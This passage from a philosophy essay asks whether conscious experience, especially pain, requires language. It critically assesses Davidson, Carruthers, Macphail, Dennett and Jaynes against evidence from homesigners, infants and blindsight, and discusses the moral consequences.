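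Davidson also argued from the example of a dog that chases a cat up a maple. Nobody can say whether the dog believes that the cat went up the maple or that it went up the tree, so perhaps the dog has no definite belief. Roskies points out that this would support a language requirement only if nothing except language could make a belief definite. Many human beliefs are not very definite either.

Even if Davidson were right that thought requires language, a baby could still feel hungry and hear its mother's voice. His conclusion would apply to experience only if experience required belief or some other kind of thought.

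### Carruthers on experience

The philosopher Peter Carruthers supplied such a link between thought and experience. Carruthers (1989), in *Brute Experience*, argued as follows:

1. An experience is conscious only if its owner can think about it consciously.
2. A thought is conscious only if its owner can think about it in turn, for example by judging that it was hasty.
3. Babies and most animals cannot think about their own thoughts.
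4. So the experiences of babies and most animals, including their pains, are not conscious.

Carruthers's evidence for unconscious experiences came from human adults. A driver who is thinking about a holiday steers round a double-parked lorry and moments later has no idea that he saw it. Someone washing dishes while listening to Schubert puts a glass between two mugs without being aware of seeing them. People with blindsight can reach for objects that they say they can't see. In each case, he argued, the information guides the person's actions but is not available for conscious thought.

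The driver is a poor example, because he may have seen the lorry consciously and forgotten it at once. Rosenthal (2025), who defends a higher-order theory himself, accepts in *Dennett, nonhuman animals, and consciousness* that such drivers are inattentive rather than literally unconscious of the road. Blindsight is better evidence, but it involves vision, and Carruthers admitted that there were no uncontroversial cases of unconscious pain. He therefore imagined a woman, Mary, who screams when someone injures her legs but sincerely says that she feels nothing. We believe that Mary feels nothing because she tells us so, but a screaming baby gives us no such report.

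Language enters this argument only indirectly. Carruthers believed that conscious thinking depends on language, at least in practice, but he did not argue for this in the paper and did not need it for his conclusion about animals. Adding it produces a language requirement for experience:

1. An experience is conscious only if its owner can have thoughts about their own mental states.
2. Only language users can have thoughts about their own mental states.
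3. So only language users have conscious experiences.

Higher-order theorists accept some version of the first step, but many of them reject the second.

Carruthers later gave up the theory behind his 1989 argument. By 2000 he thought that an experience is conscious if it is available to be thought about, even unconsciously. He then abandoned higher-order theories altogether. In *The problem of animal consciousness*, Carruthers (2017) called global broadcasting, the idea behind global workspace theory, the best empirical account of the difference between conscious and unconscious states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, which he wrote with Rocco Gennaro, explains that he no longer thinks a higher-order theory is needed to explain that difference. Explaining it had been the main reason for accepting the 1989 theory.

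### Macphail on the self

The psychologist Euan Macphail linked language to feeling by way of the self. Macphail (1998), in *The Evolution of Consciousness*, proposed that the developing capacity for language lets infants create a self, and that a self may be necessary for consciousness. Times Higher Education's *The pleasure principle and beyond* (1999), a review of the book, presents the idea as a speculation in its closing pages. As an argument, it goes like this:

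1. A being has experiences only if it has a self.
2. A being has a self only if it has the capacity for language.
3. So a being has experiences only if it has the capacity for language.

The claim that experience requires a self is plausible only if "self" just means a subject, since any pain is presumably somebody's pain. But a baby can be the subject of a pain without having any idea of itself, just as it can have a liver without having any idea of livers. Language might well help a child form an idea of itself, but it's much less clear why a child would need language to be a subject.

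Macphail first argued that no behaviour proves that a being is in pain, because an actor could behave the same way without feeling anything. He also saw no use for the feeling, since a reflex pulls a hand from danger faster than a decision could. But pain may be useful after the reflex, for instance by making someone keep their weight off a sprained ankle for a week. Even if feeling had no function, that wouldn't be a reason to think it came with language.

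Macphail's theory would not necessarily rule out consciousness in Ildefonso before he learned language. According to Times Higher Education, Macphail thought that the self might arise from the innate competence for language that Noam Chomsky attributes to all humans. Ildefonso learned to sign at 27, so he presumably had that competence, even if it had never developed normally. The theory gives more reason to doubt that the youngest infants are conscious, because they have not yet had time to create a self.

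### Dennett on how language reorganises the mind

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared the conscious mind to software running on the brain. Many processes in the brain go on at once. In his view culture, and especially the habit of talking to oneself, organises them into something like a single train of thought. His argument might run:

1. A state is conscious only if it has the right effects on memory, report and later action.
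2. In humans, the organisation that makes these effects possible comes largely from language and culture.
3. So a being without language lacks consciousness of the human kind.

In one of Dennett's examples, a person sees a long-haired woman without glasses and almost immediately remembers a different woman, who has short hair and glasses. The person then reports having seen a short-haired woman with glasses. Dennett said there is no fact of the matter about whether the person consciously saw the long hair and then forgot it, or whether the memory altered the scene before it became conscious. On his view, there are no facts about consciousness beyond its effects. If so, it makes no sense to ask whether a newborn has rich experiences that leave no trace in anything it does or remembers.

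Rosenthal objects that Dennett confuses the evidence for a conscious state with the state itself. Verbal reports help us detect other people's experiences, but most experiences pass without anyone mentioning them, and many leave no memory. The objection is good, but it assumes there is a fact about those fleeting experiences, which Dennett would dispute.

Dennett concluded that animals are probably never in conscious states. But the phrase "of the human kind" leaves much unsettled about people. Homesigners can report what they see, remember it and act on it later, so they have most of the effects Dennett thought mattered. They may lack the silent commentary that runs through many speakers' minds, but some speakers say they lack it too.

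### Jaynes on ancient pain

The psychologist Julian Jaynes made the most surprising claim of all. In a book published in 1976 he argued that people became conscious only after about 1000 BC, long after they had learned to speak. By consciousness he meant roughly an inner space in which people picture themselves acting and tell themselves about their lives. His argument was therefore chiefly about self-consciousness:

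1. Being conscious requires such an inner space.
2. People build this inner space out of metaphors in their language.
3. So people whose language lacks the right metaphors are not conscious.

In *Sensory Pain and Conscious Pain*, Jaynes (1985) extended the claim to pain. He noted that reconstructed Proto-Indo-European has words for wounds but none for pain, and that the oldest parts of the *Iliad* describe terrible injuries but hardly mention discomfort. He concluded that pain in ancient Troy was only pain behaviour.

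This is weak evidence. Scholars can reconstruct only some of the words of an unwritten language, and a poem about warriors may leave out their groans for the sake of the story. The *Iliad* does describe pain in Book 11, where Agamemnon's wound dries and he feels pains that the poet compares with those of childbirth. Jaynes could date that passage later, but he would need a reason other than its mention of pain. Above all, the lack of a word for pain does not show that people felt none. As Arbib (2016) puts it, when pain dominates our consciousness, "the word 'pain' is inessential".

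Jaynes's theory is hard to reconcile with the behavior of Ildefonso's friends. A contributor to the Julian Jaynes Society's forum, who sees Schaller's book as support for Jaynes, describes the friends introducing the youngest man by telling how his mother died when he was a baby. None of the men had a name. The contributor grants them "a simple form of consciousness" based on mime and a few signs. But if people can tell each other about their lives in mime, that kind of self-consciousness does not depend on the metaphors of a developed language.

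The table sets out how far each argument would exclude an adult homesigner.

| Argument | What it is about | What it requires | Would a homesigner qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Belief and other propositional attitudes | Interpreting other speakers | Yes, if homesign counts as a language |
| Carruthers, in 1989 | Experience | Thinking about one's own thoughts | Unclear, because nobody has tested this directly |
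| Macphail | Experience, by way of a self | The capacity for language | Probably |
| Dennett | Consciousness of the human kind | Effects on report, memory and action, organised largely by language | For the most part |
| Jaynes | Self-consciousness, extended to pain | Metaphors for an inner life | Probably not |

### Would homesigners be unconscious?

Some versions of higher-order theory would much more clearly imply that homesigners are not conscious. If representing one's own mental states takes the same understanding of minds that false-belief tasks measure, the four Nicaraguan homesigners would have no conscious experiences, because they all failed those tasks. Yet they could tell an experimenter which picture they saw.

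Hardly anyone would accept this conclusion, which would apply to more people than homesigners. Many of the hearing Spanish speakers also failed the test, as do most three-year-olds, yet a three-year-old can say that her knee hurts. A defender of the theory would have to say either that she is not in pain or that she only appears to fail the test.

It is reasonable to conclude that experience does not require whatever these tests measure. This counts against only the most demanding higher-order theories. Noticing that one's own foot hurts does not obviously require the ability to predict that another person will make a mistake, and most higher-order theorists would say they never claimed it does. In Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers's survey, only 22 per cent of respondents considered higher-order theories promising, compared with 39 per cent for global workspace theory, although respondents could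 choose any number of theories.

### How simple can a thought about oneself be?

Higher-order theorists usually reply that the necessary self-representation is much simpler. Rosenthal thinks even infants have it. A baby must learn that the sight of its mother's face goes with the sound of her voice, and that a surface that looks curved will also feel curved. No single sense can represent these connections, so Rosenthal argues that the baby needs primitive thoughts that one kind of sensation goes with another. Because these thoughts are about the baby's own sensations, they would make those sensations conscious.

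The baby might instead learn that the face goes with the voice, without thinking about seeing or hearing. Rosenthal considers this objection and answers that the baby has access to faces and voices only through its sensations. That is true, but people also see a tree only through their eyes, and they can think about the tree without thinking about their eyes.

Gennaro has made other suggestions, mostly about animals. In 1996 he proposed that an animal might think "this is different from that", where "this" and "that" refer to its experiences of red and green. He later suggested that it might have a simple concept of seeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the animal could be comparing two colours instead of two experiences, and that it could understand "seeing" as no more than having one's eyes pointed at something. In either case it would not be representing a mental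 state. If the concept is richer than that, it is harder to believe that the animal has it.

Robert Van Gulick goes further and allows the self-representation to be implicit in how an experience affects other states and behaviour. But almost anything would then qualify, because any animal that drinks, however simple, implicitly represents its thirst by drinking.

These replies leave higher-order theorists with a difficult choice. Requiring a sophisticated thought for consciousness excludes people who are plainly conscious, but requiring very little gives up much of what distinguished the theory from its rivals. The one-year-olds who asked for help when they were unsure may have thoughts of intermediate sophistication. Their behaviour is the best evidence for the reply, but it doesn't show that newborns have such thoughts.

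Rosenthal thinks that thoughts, unlike sensations, become conscious only with language. Adults attribute thoughts to children, and children learn to describe themselves in the same way. At first, a child becomes aware of a thought by noticing an inclination to say something. Rosenthal sees no other way for this awareness to arise, because he does not think non-verbal behaviour has content that could match a thought. He concludes that infants can have conscious sensations but not conscious thoughts.

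This fits the common intuition that a baby feels cold but does not reflect on the weather. It is less convincing for adults without a conventional language. A homesigner who makes the gesture for "go" with four fingers extended expresses a thought about four sheep quite precisely, and could presumably notice an inclination to make that gesture. If Rosenthal is right about how speakers become aware of their thoughts, homesigners might become aware of theirs in the same way.

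### Were symbols enough?

Defenders of a language requirement can also appeal to homesign. Ildefonso may have been a homesigner, and the four Nicaraguans certainly had symbols, so none of them is a counterexample to the claim that consciousness requires symbols of some kind.

The reply is fair, but it forces a choice about Chelsea, who first heard speech at 32 and apparently had only pointing, gesture and mime before then. If pointing and mime are symbols enough for consciousness, then many babies have what they need by about their first birthday, well before they can speak in sentences. If they are not enough, Chelsea had no conscious experiences until she was past 30, which is no easier to believe than the claim that homesigners are unconscious.

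Defenders of the view that consciousness requires language could still say that it requires pointing or something similar, and that newborns therefore aren't conscious. But this would no longer be a claim about language, and it's hard to see why a child who can't yet point should be unable to feel cold.

### Could infants' behaviour be unconscious?

Rosenthal warns that even elaborate behaviour may not involve conscious experience. In the 1960s, researchers at Cambridge removed the primary visual cortex of a monkey called Helen. After adjusting, she could find her way around obstacles, pick up tiny objects and catch flies in mid-air. The same damage abolishes conscious vision in humans, so Rosenthal has no doubt that Helen saw nothing consciously. If she could do this unconsciously, a baby could surely look at a face or reach for a toy unconsciously.

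Helen's case is a good reason not to infer experience from skilful behaviour alone. But Rosenthal has to assume that her brain worked much as a human brain does. The only human known to have lost all conscious vision in this way and kept some ability to avoid obstacles does so much less fluently than Helen did. If similarities between brains are enough to show that Helen's vision was unconscious after the operation, they should also be some evidence that a baby, who has a human brain with an intact visual cortex, sees consciously.

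Animals without language can sometimes indicate whether they saw something, as well as respond to it. In 1995, Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig tested three monkeys with damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain. The monkeys touched a screen to show where a light had appeared, and in some trials they could touch a different place to indicate "no light". When the light was in the half of their visual field affected by the damage, they chose "no light" whenever they could, but often pointed to the light correctly when they didn't have that option. They never chose "no light" when the light was in the unaffected half, and Rosenthal infers that they saw those lights consciously.

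It would be hard to train a baby to do this, but adult homesigners can already answer a gestured question about what they see. An experimenter could flash masked pictures, ask whether they saw each one, and compare their answers with how well they guess. If their answers separated seen from unseen pictures as other adults' answers do, it would be very hard to argue that all their vision was unconscious.

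### Experience without any thought about it

First-order theorists, such as Fred Dretske and Michael Tye, hold that an experience is conscious when it carries detailed information about the world or the body and makes this information available for guiding thought and action. They deny that people must also represent their own mental states to be conscious. For them, a baby that feels cold needs only to register the cold in this way, not to register that it is feeling something.

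Dretske supported this with an example of two pictures that are identical except that one has an extra spot. A viewer may look at every spot in both and still notice no difference. Dretske argued that this viewer consciously saw the extra spot without being aware of the experience that distinguished the two pictures. Higher-order theorists answer that the viewer may have been aware of seeing the spot but not of its being the difference. That answer is adequate, so the example does not refute their theories.

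First-order theorists have most trouble explaining unconscious perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient, D.F., who could not judge the angle of a slot but could post a letter through it almost normally. Her brain plainly used detailed information about the slot to guide her action. One first-order answer is that the information was available for moving her hand but not for forming beliefs. Another is that unconscious information is too coarse to count as perception, though D.F.'s accuracy makes this less convincing.

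Davidson argued that only language users have beliefs. If he is right, and conscious perceptions must be available for belief, then babies have no conscious perceptions. First-order theorists avoid this conclusion by using a much less demanding notion of belief. They still have to show that what a newborn perceives reaches some kind of thought and does not merely guide its movements. There is good evidence of this in one-year-olds who bang an object that seemed to pass through a wall, but little in newborns.

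### The argument from shared biology

A simpler argument can be made without choosing between these theories. When speaking adults burn their hands, the injury sets off activity in their nerves and brains, they pull away, and they feel pain. Adults without language have the same kinds of nerves and pain pathways and react the same way. The best explanation is that they feel pain too.

This argument is very strong for languageless adults. Growing up without language changes the brain areas that process language, but there's no known reason for it to switch off pain or vision. Ildefonso was the same man before and after he discovered in class that things have names, so someone who thinks that experience began with language has to find a point in the lessons when the fear on his face stopped being mere behaviour and became a feeling. His remark that everything "became light" isn't evidence of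 such a point, because he was talking about being able to ask questions, and he remembered the years before as miserable.

An opponent can reply that language is the difference that matters, so listing other similarities begs the question. People with severe aphasia do not settle this, because they learned a language first, and Macphail could say that the self that language created has survived. But the reply is weak without an independent reason to think that feeling depends on language, and the arguments for a language requirement do not provide a good one.

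The argument is weaker for infants because their brains differ from adults' in many ways, and nobody knows which similarities matter. If experience depends on mature activity in the prefrontal cortex, as some higher-order theorists believe, young infants may lack it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence on both sides. Disrupting the prefrontal cortex impairs people's reports of what they see. But even a lobotomy does not abolish experience entirely, while damage to visual areas can cause blindness. If activity in sensory areas is enough for experience, infants are much more likely to have it.

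Rosenthal takes this uncertainty as a reason to rely on our best theory of consciousness rather than on similarities that seem significant. Most specialists evidently disagree. In Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers's survey, 60 per cent counted behavioural markers among the best guides to infant consciousness, 59 per cent neural markers, and only 30 per cent theories. Rosenthal is right that we need some theory to explain why a marker matters. But a theory also needs evidence, and there would be very little evidence for a theory on which no adult without language feels anything.

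### What would follow for how we treat people?

If experience required language, it would seem to follow that a baby's pain, or Ildefonso's before he learned to sign, was no cause for concern. Carruthers drew a similar conclusion about animals in 1989. He argued that a doctor at an accident should treat other injured people before Mary, a hypothetical patient, even if she screams the loudest, because she feels nothing. He thought animals' pains deserve no more concern than hers.

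Carruthers thought that babies' pains were unconscious too, but he made an exception for babies because he thought adults' sympathy affects the people they will become. He compared this sympathy with talking to babies as if they understood, which helps them learn to speak.

The exception gives no reason to relieve the pain of a baby who is certain to die within days. It would also make the importance of a languageless adult's pain depend on whether anyone was going to teach him a language. Ildefonso would have had a claim to sympathy because Schaller was going to teach him, while his brother Mario might have had none. Carruthers did not discuss such adults, and he may have thought they could think about their own thoughts. But anyone who applies his reasoning to a strict language requirement will have to account for them.

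Carruthers soon gave up the moral claim as well. According to a note in a later reprint of the paper, he no longer thinks unconscious pains are unfit for sympathy. *Sympathy and subjectivity*, his 1999 article cited in the note, suggests that what matters may be whether a being's desires are frustrated, not whether the frustration feels like anything.

### Do bad consequences count against a theory?

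Times Higher Education reports that Macphail knew people might use his theory to justify mistreating infants and animals. Its reviewer thought it would be a shame if that fear kept anyone from taking the book seriously. The reviewer was right that the harm people might do if they believed a theory doesn't make the theory false.

A better objection is that the theory conflicts with something we have good reason to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* contrasts two responses to such conflicts. John Searle held that our ordinary judgement that dogs have feelings deserves more weight than philosophical doubts, while Carruthers in 1989 trusted his argument over that judgement. Neither rule is right in every case. Ordinary judgements about animals can rest only on imagining ourselves in their place. But the judgement that a languageless adult feels a burn also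 rests on his anatomy, his behaviour and often his later testimony, so a speculative theory of the self is not strong enough to overturn it.

The evidence of consciousness is weaker for newborns, so it counts less decisively against the theory that consciousness requires language. But doctors used to operate on newborns without proper anaesthesia, which is a reason not to trust a theory too far.

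### Is consciousness all that matters?

Rosenthal argues that even unconscious pain would be bad for an animal, because it disrupts the animal's life and the animal would want it to stop. Carruthers, in *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much*, suggests that consciousness may do very little even in humans, so other animals that lacked it would differ from us less than people suppose. Critics find the idea of unfelt pain suspect. *Peter Carruthers and brute experience* (2004) argues that Carruthers either relied on an absurd notion of pain or assumed what he needed to prove.

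If pain did not feel like anything, wanting it to stop might not be enough to make it matter morally. A thermostat in some sense has the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees, but we have no moral obligations to it. A person's desires, however, are part of a life with plans and relationships, and it is at least reasonable to think that thwarting them is bad for the person in ways that go beyond how it feels. Being deceived by friends, for example, may harm someone who never finds out.

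Self-consciousness may matter morally, separately from experience. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that a being's capacity to suffer is enough to make its suffering count, but that killing it is worse if it sees itself as existing over time and has plans for the future. Many people reject this because it seems to imply that killing a newborn is less bad than killing an adult. They think a newborn's life matters just as much, perhaps because of the life it has ahead of it or simply because it is human. Even on Singer's view, Ildefonso's life would matter as much as any other adult's, since he worked for food he would eat later and had friends he expected to see again.

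Some moral theories give a special place to rational agents, who can make and keep agreements. These theories have well-known trouble explaining why infants deserve protection, though their defenders usually find other grounds for it. Languageless adults are in a different position. Ildefonso could exchange work for money and money for food, so he could take part in a bargain even if he could not discuss its terms. Without language, it was harder for him to claim what others owed him, such as fair pay or an explanation for his arrest, but they did not owe him any less.
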